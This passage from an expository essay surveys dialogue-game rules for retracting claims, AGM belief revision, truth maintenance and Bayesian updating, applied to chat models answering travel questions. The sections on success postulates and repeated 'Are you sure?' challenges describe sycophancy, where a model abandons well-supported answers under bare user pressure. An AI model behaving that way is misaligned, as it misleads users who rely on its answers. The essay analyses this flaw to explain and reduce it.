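Often a speaker has no such evidence. Suppose agent 1 discovers during the dialogue that its report of the flood dates from last year. It now has no reason to think either that the river has flooded or that it hasn't. An attack requires a contradictory claim, and agent 1 has no grounds for one. The flood claim therefore stays in its store at level 2, where agent 2 can still use it. Adding the report again at a worse level would not help, because the original entry would remain.

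Black and Hunter avoid the problem by giving each agent one set of beliefs for the whole dialogue, so each agent learns only from the other. A rule against retraction does no harm under that assumption, but without it the designers need either a move for withdrawing a belief or a fuller record of where each belief came from. If agent 1 had recorded "the report is from today" as its reason for b, it could now contradict that reason and leave open whether the river has flooded.

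The results also require the agents to be honest. Under the exhaustive strategy, an agent may assert only what it can construct from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store, and it must disclose every relevant argument. If agent 2 had kept quiet about the water level, the agents would have accepted that the bridge was closed. Black and Hunter note that their dialogues look very similar to those in Henry Prakken's persuasion system. They say the main difference is how participants choose among the legal moves. Someone trying to win may hold back inconvenient information, and a ban on retraction would not prevent that.

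### Later inquiry systems

Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka extended inquiry to any number of agents, who share one store for the whole dialogue. The store only grows, but a statement in it has one of four values. It is true if there is evidence only for it, false if there is evidence only against it, inconsistent if there is both, and unknown if there is neither. There are no preference levels, so the statement about the flood would become inconsistent once agent 2 had spoken. Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka leave such conflicts to be resolved in persuasion dialogues.

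Their main results concern when to stop looking for evidence. Agents using the "narrow-minded" strategy drop a question as soon as they have any evidence about it, while agents using the "open-minded" strategy never drop one. In their example, three agents are deciding whether to enter a building, which depends partly on where a suspect is. Once one rule gives an answer about the suspect's location, the narrow-minded agents drop that question, so an agent with another relevant rule never uses it. The agents end with "unknown", although their combined knowledge gives "true". They would have reached the right answer if that agent had used its rule first.

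Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka prove that the open-minded strategy is sound and complete and that the narrow-minded one is neither. Participants who keep every statement on record can therefore still go wrong if they treat a question as closed too early. In this system, the agents' own beliefs stay fixed and nobody withholds information, so it cannot handle the out-of-date flood report.

Open-minded agents have long dialogues. *A stability-based approach to inquiry dialogues in agent argumentation*, a thesis from Utrecht University, describes three systems in which the agents stop asking once they are certain that the outcome can no longer change. This test is stricter than merely having some evidence, so it should avoid the narrow-minded agents' mistake. In experiments where the agents tried to minimise either dialogue length or the number of observations shared, these systems generally did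 better than exhaustive ones. The more expressive versions did not perform well on large problems.

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) describes a game for medical experts that lets participants retract proposals. Each participant has a store, and a shared store holds what they have agreed on. When someone explicitly agrees to a proposal, it is added to the shared store. When someone asks for an explanation, justification or clarification of it, it is removed from the shared store but stays in the individual ones. A participant who cannot justify a proposal retracts it, which removes it from both their own store and the shared one.

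In the main example, a psychologist proposes testing a patient's levels of three hormones, including T3. A general practitioner agrees, so all three tests go into the shared store. An endocrinologist then asks why they need to test T3, which removes that test from the store. The psychologist explains that it would rule out an overactive thyroid, and the general practitioner accepts the explanation, but the test stays out of the store. The endocrinologist argues that the test is unnecessary, and the final agreement omits it.

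Shaheen and colleagues compare this with a version in which the endocrinologist gives the objection without asking a question first. The psychologist accepts the objection, yet the T3 test stays in the shared store, because only a request or a retraction removes an agreed item. A question therefore affects the store more than a good reason does, whereas in Black and Hunter's system a stronger argument can change a conclusion and a question cannot. To prevent items from staying in the store after a successful objection, Shaheen and colleagues require participants to ask for a proposal's justification or explanation before giving a counterargument. The researchers accept that this makes discussions longer.

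In this game, participants can retract diagnoses, recommendations and concerns, but not observations about the patient or the rules they reason with. A doctor who has misread the patient's chart can withdraw the resulting diagnosis but not the mistaken observation behind it.

Six final-year medical students tried a web version of the game in groups of three, with the details of a thyroid case divided unequally among them. In interviews afterwards, one said the lack of an "I disagree" option was useful because a colleague might take a bare disagreement personally. Shaheen and colleagues designed the study to find usability problems, so it gives no evidence on whether these rules for removing claims lead to better diagnoses.

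## Rules for taking back a claim

In the medical dialogue game that Shaheen and colleagues designed, a doctor may withdraw a diagnosis but not an observation. Walton and Krabbe's book and Krabbe's later paper on retraction offer a general theory of such differences. In this theory, a rule must specify whether a speaker may withdraw a given claim, whether the speaker must give a reason, and which other claims the speaker must then withdraw too.

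Krabbe thinks our intuitions about retraction conflict partly because we have different kinds of conversation in mind. Even persuasion dialogues vary. In a permissive one, the participants explore what really matters to each of them and may reconsider. In a rigorous one, they concentrate on a single issue and argue only from commitments they have clearly expressed.

### Four kinds of commitment

The rules also depend on the kind of commitment. For permissive discussions, Krabbe proposes the following:

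| Kind | What it is | May the speaker withdraw it? | Does the speaker owe a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | A claim the speaker must defend if challenged | Yes | No |
| Presumption | A concession that stands until someone gives good evidence against it | Yes | Yes |
| Free concession | A concession the speaker grants freely during the discussion | Yes | No |
| Fixed concession | An axiom both sides have agreed on, or a principle the speaker turns out to hold | Not within the dialogue | The question does not arise |

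Peter and Olga's argument about the skating weather illustrates the rule for assertions. Peter claims that the fine weather is holding because, according to John, that is the forecast in the almanac. Olga asks what good the almanac is. Peter replies, "Well, perhaps not much," and refers her to the weather reports instead. He need not explain why he has lost faith in the almanac, because he is giving in to Olga on this point. But if he withdrew the thesis itself, he would lose the discussion. Krabbe adds that a speaker should be able to withdraw a statement as an assertion and leave it as a concession. For example, Peter could stop vouching for the almanac but still let Olga argue from it.

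Krabbe illustrates presumptions with another pair, Wilma and Bruce, and supposes that people generally trust the almanac. Wilma says the skating weather is holding because the almanac says so, and Bruce answers, "So what?" In Krabbe's reading, Bruce grants that the almanac says so but questions whether it is right. Wilma replies, "You usually trust the almanac. Why not in this case?" Bruce now has to give a reason for his doubt, even though Wilma put forward the thesis. He might say that this year's edition is full of misprints.

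Free concessions are easier to withdraw. When Olga says "So what?" to Peter, she grants his claim that the almanac forecasts good weather. Peter tells her that, according to John, the almanac can't be wrong about this. Olga then takes back her concession by saying, "Perhaps it isn't in the almanac." Krabbe would forbid this in a rigorous discussion but might tolerate it in a permissive one. He would not let Peter demand a reason, because they would end up arguing about Olga's change of mind instead of Peter's thesis.

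An axiom is a concession that both sides have agreed to keep throughout the dialogue, so anyone who rejects it leaves the dialogue. But no claim is an axiom in every dialogue. Doctors discussing a patient may treat as axioms some principles of medicine that philosophers may debate. This suggests an answer to Woods's complaint about games that protect elementary steps of logic. Logicians who disagree about one of those steps need a dialogue in which it is not an axiom.

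The remaining fixed concessions, which Krabbe calls principles, come from what he and Walton call the dark side of a person's commitments. Others have to infer these commitments from the person's background or behaviour, including what they have said elsewhere, and the person may be unaware of them. Light-side commitments are the ones a person takes on openly by speaking in the dialogue. In another version of the skating discussion, Olga questions the almanac and Peter reminds her that she has always said she trusted it completely. "I really adore the almanac," she admits. Her trust in the almanac is now on the light side, and she may not withdraw it for the rest of the dialogue, though Peter need not trust the almanac himself.

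The ban on withdrawing principles is the least convincing of these rules. Someone who discovers during an argument how much she has relied on the almanac may well decide she shouldn't have. Krabbe suggests that she would then end the current dialogue and perhaps start a new one. This leaves her free to change her mind, but it also makes the ban rather weak, since she can escape it by starting again.

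### What falls with a withdrawn claim

Peter's argument from the almanac had three premises, two of them unstated:

- q: John says that the almanac forecasts good skating weather.
- r: What John says is right.
- s: What the almanac says is right.

Together they supported his thesis p, that the skating weather is holding. After Peter withdrew s, Olga asked whether John could be trusted. The question was pointless because the argument had already failed without s, and nothing else in the discussion depended on John.

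Walton and Krabbe therefore have a rule called internal stability adjustment, "internal" because it concerns the speaker's own arguments. When a speaker withdraws a premise, the rule also removes the argument's other premises and any reasons the speaker gave for the withdrawn premise. Any reasons supporting these are removed in turn. Peter's commitments shrink from {p, q, r, s} to {p}. He still claims that the weather is holding, but must defend the claim with a different argument.

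Krabbe credits Reed (*Commentary on Krabbe*, 1999) with convincing him that withdrawing a premise should remove its companions only if they are linked. Premises are linked if they support a conclusion only together, as q, r and s do, and convergent if each supports it separately. Suppose Peter had offered the almanac and the weather reports as two separate reasons. If he then withdrew the almanac, the original rule would have removed the weather reports too, although they were still good evidence.

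The rule also needs a limit for premises that support more than one argument. If Peter had also relied on John's word about the thickness of the ice, Olga would have had good reason to ask whether John could be trusted. Krabbe justified dropping r on the grounds that it had no other function in the dialogue, so the rule should apply only to premises that have no other function.

External stability adjustment concerns the other side's arguments. A participant who grants all the premises of an argument, including the unstated ones, must grant its conclusion. So a participant who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. If the other side has argued for that premise, the participant must reject a premise of that argument too, and so on.

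In Krabbe's example, Peter says that the almanac forecasts good skating weather, and Olga asks how he knows. He says that John told him, and she replies, "I see." When Peter asks whether she now agrees that the weather is holding, she says that it depends, and asks whether the almanac really said so and what exactly John said. To reject Peter's conclusion, she chooses to doubt that the almanac contains the forecast. Because Peter supported that premise with John's report, she must also doubt either the report or John's reliability, and she chooses the report. Hamblin's Resolve move also lets the hearer choose which statement to give up, but it does not go back through the reasons given for that statement.

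External adjustment discourages casual retraction because Olga may run out of premises that are easy to withdraw. She might need a reason to reject a presumption, and she can't reject a principle at all. She may also have used one of the premises in an argument of her own.

Wilma argues from the almanac that the skating weather is holding, and Bruce points out that the same almanac forecasts a storm. Wilma asks why anyone should trust the almanac. But she has just relied on it, and under Walton and Krabbe's rules either side may use anything the other asserts. If she won't let Bruce use the almanac, she can't use it either. She gives up her argument and turns to the weather reports, though she doesn't have to give Bruce a reason for doubting the almanac.

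Neither adjustment covers a hearer who accepted a conclusion because of a premise that the speaker later withdraws. Suppose Olga relies only on the almanac when she grants that the weather is holding, and Peter then admits that the almanac is unreliable. Internal adjustment removes Peter's premises, and external adjustment applies only if Olga wants to reject the conclusion, so she remains committed to it. White was in the same situation in Woods and Walton's circular argument when he stopped trusting Jones but went on trusting Smith.

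Van der Leer (2026), in *Commitments, beliefs and expectations in conversation*, reports that theorists disagree about whether withdrawing a commitment should also remove its logical consequences. Removing all of them would discard claims that have independent support, and keeping all of them would leave some claims with no support. Whether to keep a particular consequence depends on what else supports it, so a rule based only on logical consequence can't settle the question.

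### A strict discussion inside a permissive one

A permissive discussion can reach a stalemate even when the participants agree on a lot. Suppose Olga grants that the wind is in the east, that an east wind always brings frost, and that frost always means good skating weather. But she won't grant that there will be good skating weather, which Peter thinks plainly follows. In Walton and Krabbe's model, Peter may demand that they settle this point in a rigorous dialogue inside the main one. If he wins, Olga has to grant the point; otherwise the main discussion continues where it left off.

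Devereux and Reed, in *Strategic Argumentation in Rigorous Persuasion Dialogue*, summarise Walton and Krabbe's rules for a strict game of this kind, called RPD0. The opponent, here Olga, may only challenge or concede what the proponent puts to her, and can never take back a concession. She loses if she concedes the disputed point, or if she contradicts herself by challenging something she is already committed to. The proponent has the initiative throughout but may raise only a limited number of entirely new points, and he loses when he has no defence left.

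A ban on retraction makes sense here because Olga and Peter are testing what follows from her present position, and if she could change it halfway through, they would be testing something else. The medieval respondent in the Obligation game had to keep his answers for much the same reason. When the main discussion resumes, Olga may change her mind about the skating weather, but only if she also withdraws one of the concessions that Peter used to win. For example, she might deny that an east wind always brings frost.

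Both the strict game and external adjustment assume that the premises guarantee the conclusion, but everyday reasons seldom do. Olga can grant that the almanac is usually right and that it forecasts good weather, and still doubt the forecast because she can see dark clouds. She has not contradicted herself, so she should not have to withdraw either concession.

Devereux and Reed designed a version of the strict game in which one argument can defeat another. The opponent still can't withdraw concessions, but conceding the proponent's arguments no longer commits her to his conclusion. In one example, the proponent persuades the opponent to accept an argument that defeats an objection to his thesis. The opponent knows that this argument also counts against the thesis, and the proponent eventually gives up. Peter might make this mistake by telling Olga that a north wind will prevent a thaw, if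 she knows that north winds bring heavy snow, which would cover the ice.

### What "I take that back" leaves behind

Taking back a claim adjusts the participants' commitments, but the claim may already have affected the conversation in other ways. In *Nevermind*, Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024) give the example of Shannon, who tells Raymond that Albert will arrive in fifteen minutes. Raymond says he will set the table. Shannon then takes her claim back because Albert has texted that he is stuck at work, and Raymond says he'll set the table anyway. Shannon is no longer answerable for the truth of her claim, but she still made it, so she can't reply that she never said Albert would be there soon.

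Bussière-Caraes and colleagues explain this by separating three effects of an utterance. The locutionary effect is that the speaker said certain words. The illocutionary effect is what the speaker did by saying them, such as taking on a commitment. Perlocutionary effects are further consequences, such as surprising the hearer. Retraction cancels only the illocutionary effect. When a lawyer withdraws a statement in court, nobody may rely on it, but it stays in the transcript and may still influence the jury. A lawyer might even make a statement knowing the judge will order it withdrawn. Claims left in the conversation similarly misled one of the models in *Knowledge After Collapse*.

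Retraction also affects the common ground, which is the information that the participants jointly accept. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues represent it as the set of possible situations that the participants have not ruled out. Let G be that set at the start of a conversation, R the situations in which it is raining, and B those in which Shannon and Albert own a blue umbrella. The conversation then goes as follows:

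1. Shannon says that it is raining, and Albert believes her. The common ground becomes G ∩ R, the situations in G in which it is raining.
2. Albert fetches an umbrella and remarks that it is blue. The common ground becomes G ∩ R ∩ B.
3. Shannon looks out of the window and says that she was wrong about the rain.

If the two of them went back to G, the common ground before Shannon's mistake, they would lose the information about the umbrella. The right result is G ∩ B, which they reach by going back to G and replaying everything since then except the withdrawn claim. Shannon can then add that it isn't raining. If she had said so without first retracting her claim, she would have contradicted herself.

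Van der Leer describes a theory called Commitment Space Semantics, in which a speaker retracts a claim by returning the conversation to an earlier state. Taken literally, this would also erase everything added since then, including the blue umbrella. His own system has no way to retract a claim, which he considers its main limitation. Once any speaker has made inconsistent commitments, the system treats every later move by any speaker as inadmissible.

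Replaying the conversation can also remove a conclusion whose premise the speaker has retracted. If someone says "A, therefore B" and later retracts A, the inference no longer establishes B in the replay, whereas internal stability adjustment would have left B in place. But this works only if the speaker said "therefore", or something like it, to show that B rests on A. Peter stated his conclusion first and gave the almanac as his reason only when Olga asked, so a replay without the almanac would leave his conclusion in place, even if he had no other reason for it.

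Bussière-Caraes and colleagues accept that people may need to work out together what is left after a retraction. In one of their examples, Shannon plans a weekend trip around John's forecast of rain, which he then retracts. She can keep her plans for buying petrol, but may no longer need an umbrella and might now want to go to the beach. She might ask, "Wait, so what are we packing now?" Krabbe's adjustments make retraction burdensome for the person who retracts, but this example shows that it can burden the hearer too.

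Bussière-Caraes and colleagues regard a retraction as a proposal that the hearer may reject, because retracting requires the hearer's cooperation. In their example, Shannon bets Raymond sixpence that it will rain, and he accepts. When she sees the forecast and tries to take the bet back, he tells her it is too late. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues recognise that a general can cancel an order without her soldiers' consent, but attribute this to her rank.

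This account is more persuasive for bets and promises than for factual claims. Raymond can hold Shannon to a bet, but he can't make her keep vouching for the claim that Albert is on his way. He can argue that she was right the first time, or blame her for the wasted effort of setting the table. So a speaker can stop vouching for a factual claim without the hearer's permission, but can't undo what the hearer has done because of it.

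### Whether an adviser owes a reason

Krabbe tentatively proposes that nobody has to defend retracting an assertion, though only within the dialogue where they retract it. Whether the hearer relied on the assertion matters for this rule. It works well for Peter and Olga. Olga was attacking the argument from the almanac, so she loses nothing when Peter drops it and doesn't need to know why he did.

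Someone asking a chat model for advice usually wants a correct answer, not to win an argument with it. Suppose a model tells a user that her train leaves at nine, and she orders a taxi. She then types "Are you sure?", and the model replies that the train leaves at ten. She now has two incompatible answers from the same source and a taxi to rearrange. Unless the model gives a reason for the change, she can't tell whether it found a mistake or gave in because she questioned it.

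She also can't tell which of the model's other answers to doubt. The time it gave for her return train is probably wrong too if it used last winter's timetable, but may be fine if it misread one line of the current one.

Krabbe begins his paper with a retraction that calls for a reason. Someone promises to be home at six because guests are coming to dinner, then phones to say it will probably be ten. Krabbe thinks the caller should expect severe questioning unless they have a serious reason. This is a promise rather than an assertion, but the partner needs an explanation largely because they made plans around it, and people make plans around assertions too. Van der Leer points out that commitments are useful because they let others plan on the expectation that the speaker will stand by them.

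An adviser's claim therefore needs a combination of rules missing from Krabbe's classification. The adviser should be ready to defend the claim while it stands, as with an assertion, and to give a reason for withdrawing it, as with a presumption. An adviser who has run out of evidence can still meet both demands by saying "I can't find any support for what I told you", which lets the adviser admit that the defence has failed and explain the withdrawal. In Black and Hunter's system, the agent with the out-of-date flood report had no way to make such an admission.

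One objection is that a duty to explain would discourage retraction, which may already be too rare. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* (2025) found that three small models retracted at most about a quarter of their wrong answers, even though separate questions showed they could recognise those answers as wrong. An explanation therefore shouldn't be a condition of withdrawing a claim. The user should stop relying on the nine o'clock train as soon as the model withdraws its claim about it, even if the explanation is brief or comes later. Krabbe's worry about sidetracking the discussion also matters less here, because the user is in the conversation to find out which answer to trust.

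A model may also give a plausible explanation that has little to do with why its answer changed. The most useful reason is therefore one the user can check, such as the relevant line of the current timetable. If the model can't give one, she should look up the train herself before changing the taxi.

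## Belief revision: which claims to give up, and on how much evidence

A user has one free day in a city, a Monday, and asks a chat model whether she can visit the museum then. The model finds the museum's web page, which lists it as open daily. It tells her the museum is open on Mondays and plans a visit for that day. She then sends the model a notice from the museum, dated yesterday, which lists it as closed on Mondays.

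The dialogue rules discussed so far allow the model to withdraw its answer and probably require it to give her a reason. But they don't determine which of the claims behind the answer was wrong, or how much more weight a notice should get than a user's doubt alone. Theories of belief revision address both questions.

The model's reasoning involves five claims:

- B: The museum's page lists it as open daily.
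- B → A: If the page lists it as open daily, it opens on Mondays.
- A: The museum opens on Mondays.
- A → C: If it opens on Mondays, the user should visit on Monday.
- C: The user should visit the museum on Monday.

The model read B on the page, took the two conditionals for granted, and inferred A and C.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

Most work on belief revision starts from the AGM theory, which takes its name from the initials of its creators. Before Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) published *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón and Makinson had studied changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences. Their theory represents a believer by a belief set K, which contains a number of sentences and everything that follows from them logically. There are three ways to change it:

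- Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity, which takes its name from the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision by means of the other two:

K \* p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

When the model accepts the notice, p is "not-A", so the model first gives up the claim that the museum opens on Mondays and then adds the claim that it doesn't.

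Contraction is the counterpart of retraction. If the user had shown only that the web page was three years old, the model should have contracted by A and stopped there, because an old page is no evidence that the museum is closed. But contraction removes more than Hamblin's "No commitment S" does. A model that deleted A but kept both B and B → A would still be committed to A, because A follows from them.

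### Which claims have to go

The AGM theory requires a believer to give up as little as possible. Three of the model's claims are not inferred from others: B, B → A and A → C. The largest groups of these that don't imply A, called remainders, are {B, A → C} and {B → A, A → C}. In AGM contraction, a selection function picks the best remainders, and the believer keeps only the claims they have in common. If one remainder ranks higher, the model gives up either B or B → A. If they rank equally, it gives up both.

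Logic alone permits all three results, but they are not equally sensible. Giving up B means denying that the page lists the museum as open daily, which anyone can check by opening the page. B → A is more doubtful, because it depends on the page being accurate and up to date. The model should therefore keep B and give up B → A.

Gärdenfors proposed that believers rank their beliefs by epistemic entrenchment and give up the least entrenched first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the ranking reflects how useful a belief is in inquiry, so a law of nature should usually outrank a single fact. In the museum case, the single fact outranks the generalisation "this page is accurate" because that generalisation is only a working assumption.

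Write p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q", and p < q for "p is less entrenched than q". If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because nobody can give up q and keep p. Two beliefs taken together are as entrenched as the weaker of them. When a believer contracts by p, which must not be a logical truth, the rule for any other belief q is:

q stays if and only if p < (p or q).

Roughly, q stays if the believer has grounds for it that would survive the loss of p. Suppose that B is more entrenched than B → A. Since A follows from the two together, A is at least as entrenched as B → A. But B → A also follows from A, so it is at least as entrenched as A. They are therefore equally entrenched, and contraction by A has these results:

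| Claim | Is "A or the claim" more entrenched than A? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yes, because B is more entrenched than A | Stays |
| B → A | No, because "A or (B → A)" is equivalent to B → A | Goes |
| A → C | Yes, because "A or (A → C)" is a logical truth | Stays |
| C | Only if the model has another reason for a Monday visit | Goes, unless it has one |

Obtaining the ranking is the hard part. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that AGM requires such preferences but gives little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts. In the museum example, the ranking came from what we know about web pages, not from the theory.

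The date on the notice also matters. If the web page was wrong all along, the model should revise its beliefs as just described. But if the museum changed its hours yesterday, the model's answer may have been true until then. Logicians call this second kind of change "updating". One way to handle it is to attach a time to each sentence, so that the model can keep both "open on Mondays, as of last month" and "closed on Mondays, as of yesterday".

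### Recovery and the beliefs that come back

AGM's most disputed requirement is the recovery postulate:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Under the recovery postulate, a believer who gives up p and then accepts it again gets back everything she believed at the start. This seems right for someone who briefly thinks she has lost the dollar in her pocket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where it seems wrong. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. She then learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery requires her to believe again in both the son and the daughter, although she read about them in a novel.

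The third row of the table shows why. Contraction by A never removes A → C, since "A or (A → C)" is a logical truth, and the same holds for every other conditional "if A, then q" where q was an original belief. The reader therefore keeps "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", and concludes that Cleopatra had both as soon as the reader learns that she had a child.

A chat model could make this mistake. Suppose it had also read on the page that the museum opens at ten on Mondays, and it withdraws A because the page is old. If it then finds that the museum opens on Monday evenings for concerts, recovery brings back the ten o'clock opening along with A, although the model has no new evidence for that time.

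Logicians have found it hard to drop recovery without causing other problems. Severe withdrawal avoids recovery, but it has the consequence that for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them also removes the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these unrelated beliefs would make her lose the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for belief sets that avoids recovery.

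### Belief bases and truth maintenance

The difficulty comes partly from treating every consequence of a belief the same way as the belief itself. A belief base contains only what the believer holds independently. Everything else is derived, and is lost when its support is removed. If the model's base is {B, B → A, A → C} and it removes B → A, then A and C are both lost, because neither was in the base. Recovery fails for belief bases, as it should. If the ten o'clock opening was in the base, it is removed along with A, because it implies A, and learning about the concerts does not bring it back.

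Two people can accept the same conclusions and still need to respond differently to the same news, depending on how their beliefs are connected. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that a Liberal politician will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose it, Abe still expects her to vote in favour, but Bob now expects her not to.

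A program can go further and record the reason for every conclusion. The computer scientist Jon Doyle built such a program, which he called a truth maintenance system, in 1979. It labels each claim "in" if the program currently accepts it and "out" if not. A claim is in when at least one of its recorded reasons holds, and a reason may require some claims to be in and others to be out. In the museum case, the record might look like this:

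| Claim | Recorded reason | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the page lists the museum as open daily | The model read the page | In | In |
| N: a later notice contradicts the page | The user sent the notice | Out | In |
| A: the museum opens on Mondays | B is in and N is out | In | Out |
| C: the user should visit on Monday | A is in | In | Out |

The model has to reopen C because A was the only recorded reason for it. The notice alone doesn't require this, since "the user should visit on Monday" contradicts "the museum is closed on Mondays" only if the model also holds that she shouldn't visit a closed museum. If the model had also recommended lunch at a café next door, the closure wouldn't contradict that either, though there might no longer be a reason to eat there. A model that made the minimal change needed to keep these sentences consistent could therefore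 keep both plans.

Reopening C does not mean accepting its opposite, because C may have other support. For example, the user might have a ticket for a Monday evening concert at the museum, which would be a separate reason to visit. Truth maintenance covers conclusions that still stand after a premise is given up, which Walton and Krabbe's stability adjustments do not.

Doyle's program also keeps claims that are out, along with their reasons. If we learn that the notice belongs to another museum, N goes out, and A and C come back in. Recovery was meant to achieve this, but in Doyle's program a claim returns only if its own reason holds again. The program also requires support to be non-circular, so Smith and Jones, who vouched for each other at the bank, would both be out until somebody else vouched for one of them.

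### Why a model should not always accept new information

In all this the model accepted the notice. AGM makes acceptance compulsory through the success postulate for revision:

p ∈ K \* p.

The believer comes to believe the new information, whatever it is. Suppose that instead of sending a notice, the user types "No, it's closed on Mondays." If the model treats her claim as the new information, it must now believe that the museum is closed. If she then types "Actually, I think it's open", it must believe that. Its beliefs about the museum depend only on her latest message, which is an extreme form of sycophancy.

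The success postulate causes problems even when no user is involved. A believer who accepted one self-contradictory input would be committed to everything, as in a logically closed commitment store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person may reasonably find some statements too implausible to believe under any circumstances.

Defenders can reply that AGM assumes that new information is more reliable than the old beliefs, so a sensible believer checks it before revising. On this view, the model should revise by "the user typed that the museum is closed", which is certainly true. This reply saves the postulate, but the model still has to decide whether the museum is closed.

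A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" doesn't contain a claim to accept, so the nearest AGM operation is contraction by the challenged claim. Contraction has its own success postulate, which requires the believer to give up the claim unless it is a logical truth. A model that treated each bare challenge as an instruction to contract would therefore give up every factual claim that a user questioned.

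Non-prioritized revision drops the requirement that new information always wins. It has several versions:

- In semi-revision, the believer adds the new sentence, then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of the old ones, depending on which have less epistemic value.
- In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, certain core beliefs are immune, and the believer rejects anything inconsistent with them.
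- In credibility-limited revision, the believer revises by sentences in a credible set and ignores all others.
- In selective revision, the believer may accept part of what she hears.

Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001) gave postulates for revision of this kind and characterised five ways to construct it. Shielded contraction is a matching operation for withdrawals, in which the believer refuses to give up certain beliefs.

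Each version would let the model resist the user's unsupported claim, but not all of them handle the notice well. If the model put A among its core beliefs, it would reject the notice too, and become stubborn instead of sycophantic. Credibility-limited revision has a different problem because its credible set contains sentences, not sources. The user and the museum may both provide the sentence "The museum is closed on Mondays." To accept it only from the museum, the model has to record who said it and on what basis.

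Semi-revision seems closest to what we want, because it compares the new claim with the old ones. But to make that comparison, the model needs a measure of how strongly each piece of evidence supports or undermines A.

### How far a challenge should lower confidence

Bayes' rule provides such a measure. Let P(A) be the model's confidence in A before it receives some evidence E. Its confidence afterwards should be:

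P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not-A) × P(not-A)].

It is easier to calculate with odds, the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is P(E | A) ÷ P(E | not-A), the probability of the evidence E if claim A is true divided by its probability if A is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence leaves the probability of A unchanged, and if it is below 1, the evidence makes A less probable.

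The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose the model is 0.8 confident that the museum opens on Mondays, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that users ask "Are you sure?" after 30 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. A single bare challenge then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6. For the notice, suppose the chance of seeing one like it is 1 per cent if the museum opens on Mondays and 20 per cent if it doesn't, which gives a ratio of 0.05.

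| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds on A afterwards | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 4 | 0.80 |
| One bare challenge | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| The notice | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

After the bare challenge, the model should still tell the user that the museum opens on Mondays, perhaps a little less firmly, and it might check the page again. After the notice, it should withdraw the claim. Keeping the claim in the first case doesn't mean ignoring the user. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, so some change is proper and only an excessive change is sycophantic.

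Whether a model should stop asserting a claim A after a user questions it depends on how confident the model was. If it gave A a probability of 0.8, the challenge would bring A below even odds only if users were more than four times as likely to question a wrong answer as a right one. If it started at 0.55, a bare challenge that was about 1.7 times as likely after a wrong answer would lower A to 0.42, and the model would be right to stop asserting it. The setting matters too. When an experimenter types "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question is no evidence against A, though a model can't be expected to know this.

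Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge whether a change is warranted by the support available when the model makes it, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. The model was therefore right to withdraw A even if the notice was a convincing prank. A model that gave in to the user's bare "No, it's closed" was correct only by luck if the claim turned out to be true.

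The Bayesian approach has no success postulate, so new evidence changes the model's confidence but need not make it give up the old claim. The approach is also hard to reconcile with AGM's belief sets. Suppose a travel plan depends on ten independent claims and the model is 0.9 confident in each. The chance that all ten are true is only about 0.35. Under AGM, a model that accepts each claim must also accept that all ten are true, whereas a Bayesian model should expect at least one to be false.

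### Why repetition adds little

Suppose the user asks "Are you sure?" five times. A model that counted each challenge as independent evidence would multiply its odds by 0.6 each time. Its odds would fall from 4 to 0.31 and its confidence to 0.24, almost as low as it would be after the notice, so the model would give up a well-supported answer because the user was persistent.

The mistake is to use the same ratio for every challenge. The ratio for the second challenge should compare how likely she is to ask again if A is true with how likely she is to if A is false, given that she has already asked once. If she asks again only because she is still uneasy or doesn't like the answer, she is about equally likely to do so whether or not A is true, so the ratio is close to 1. Confidence then stays near 0.71 however often she asks.

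Statisticians have a formula for the general case. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give it for estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of ρ between any two. The number of independent estimates that k of them are worth is:

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Five estimates count as five independent ones when ρ = 0, as 1.67 when ρ = 0.5, and as one when they are exact copies (ρ = 1). If we use 1.67 as a rough guide for the museum, the five challenges would lower the model's confidence to about 0.63, and the model would still keep A.

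Journalists already apply a version of this principle. According to *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), the newsroom rule requiring two sources means independent sources, so ten newspapers that print the same agency report count as one. Similarly, when AI systems consult one another, three agents that rely on the same documents or tools may provide much less independent information than three messages suggest, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026).

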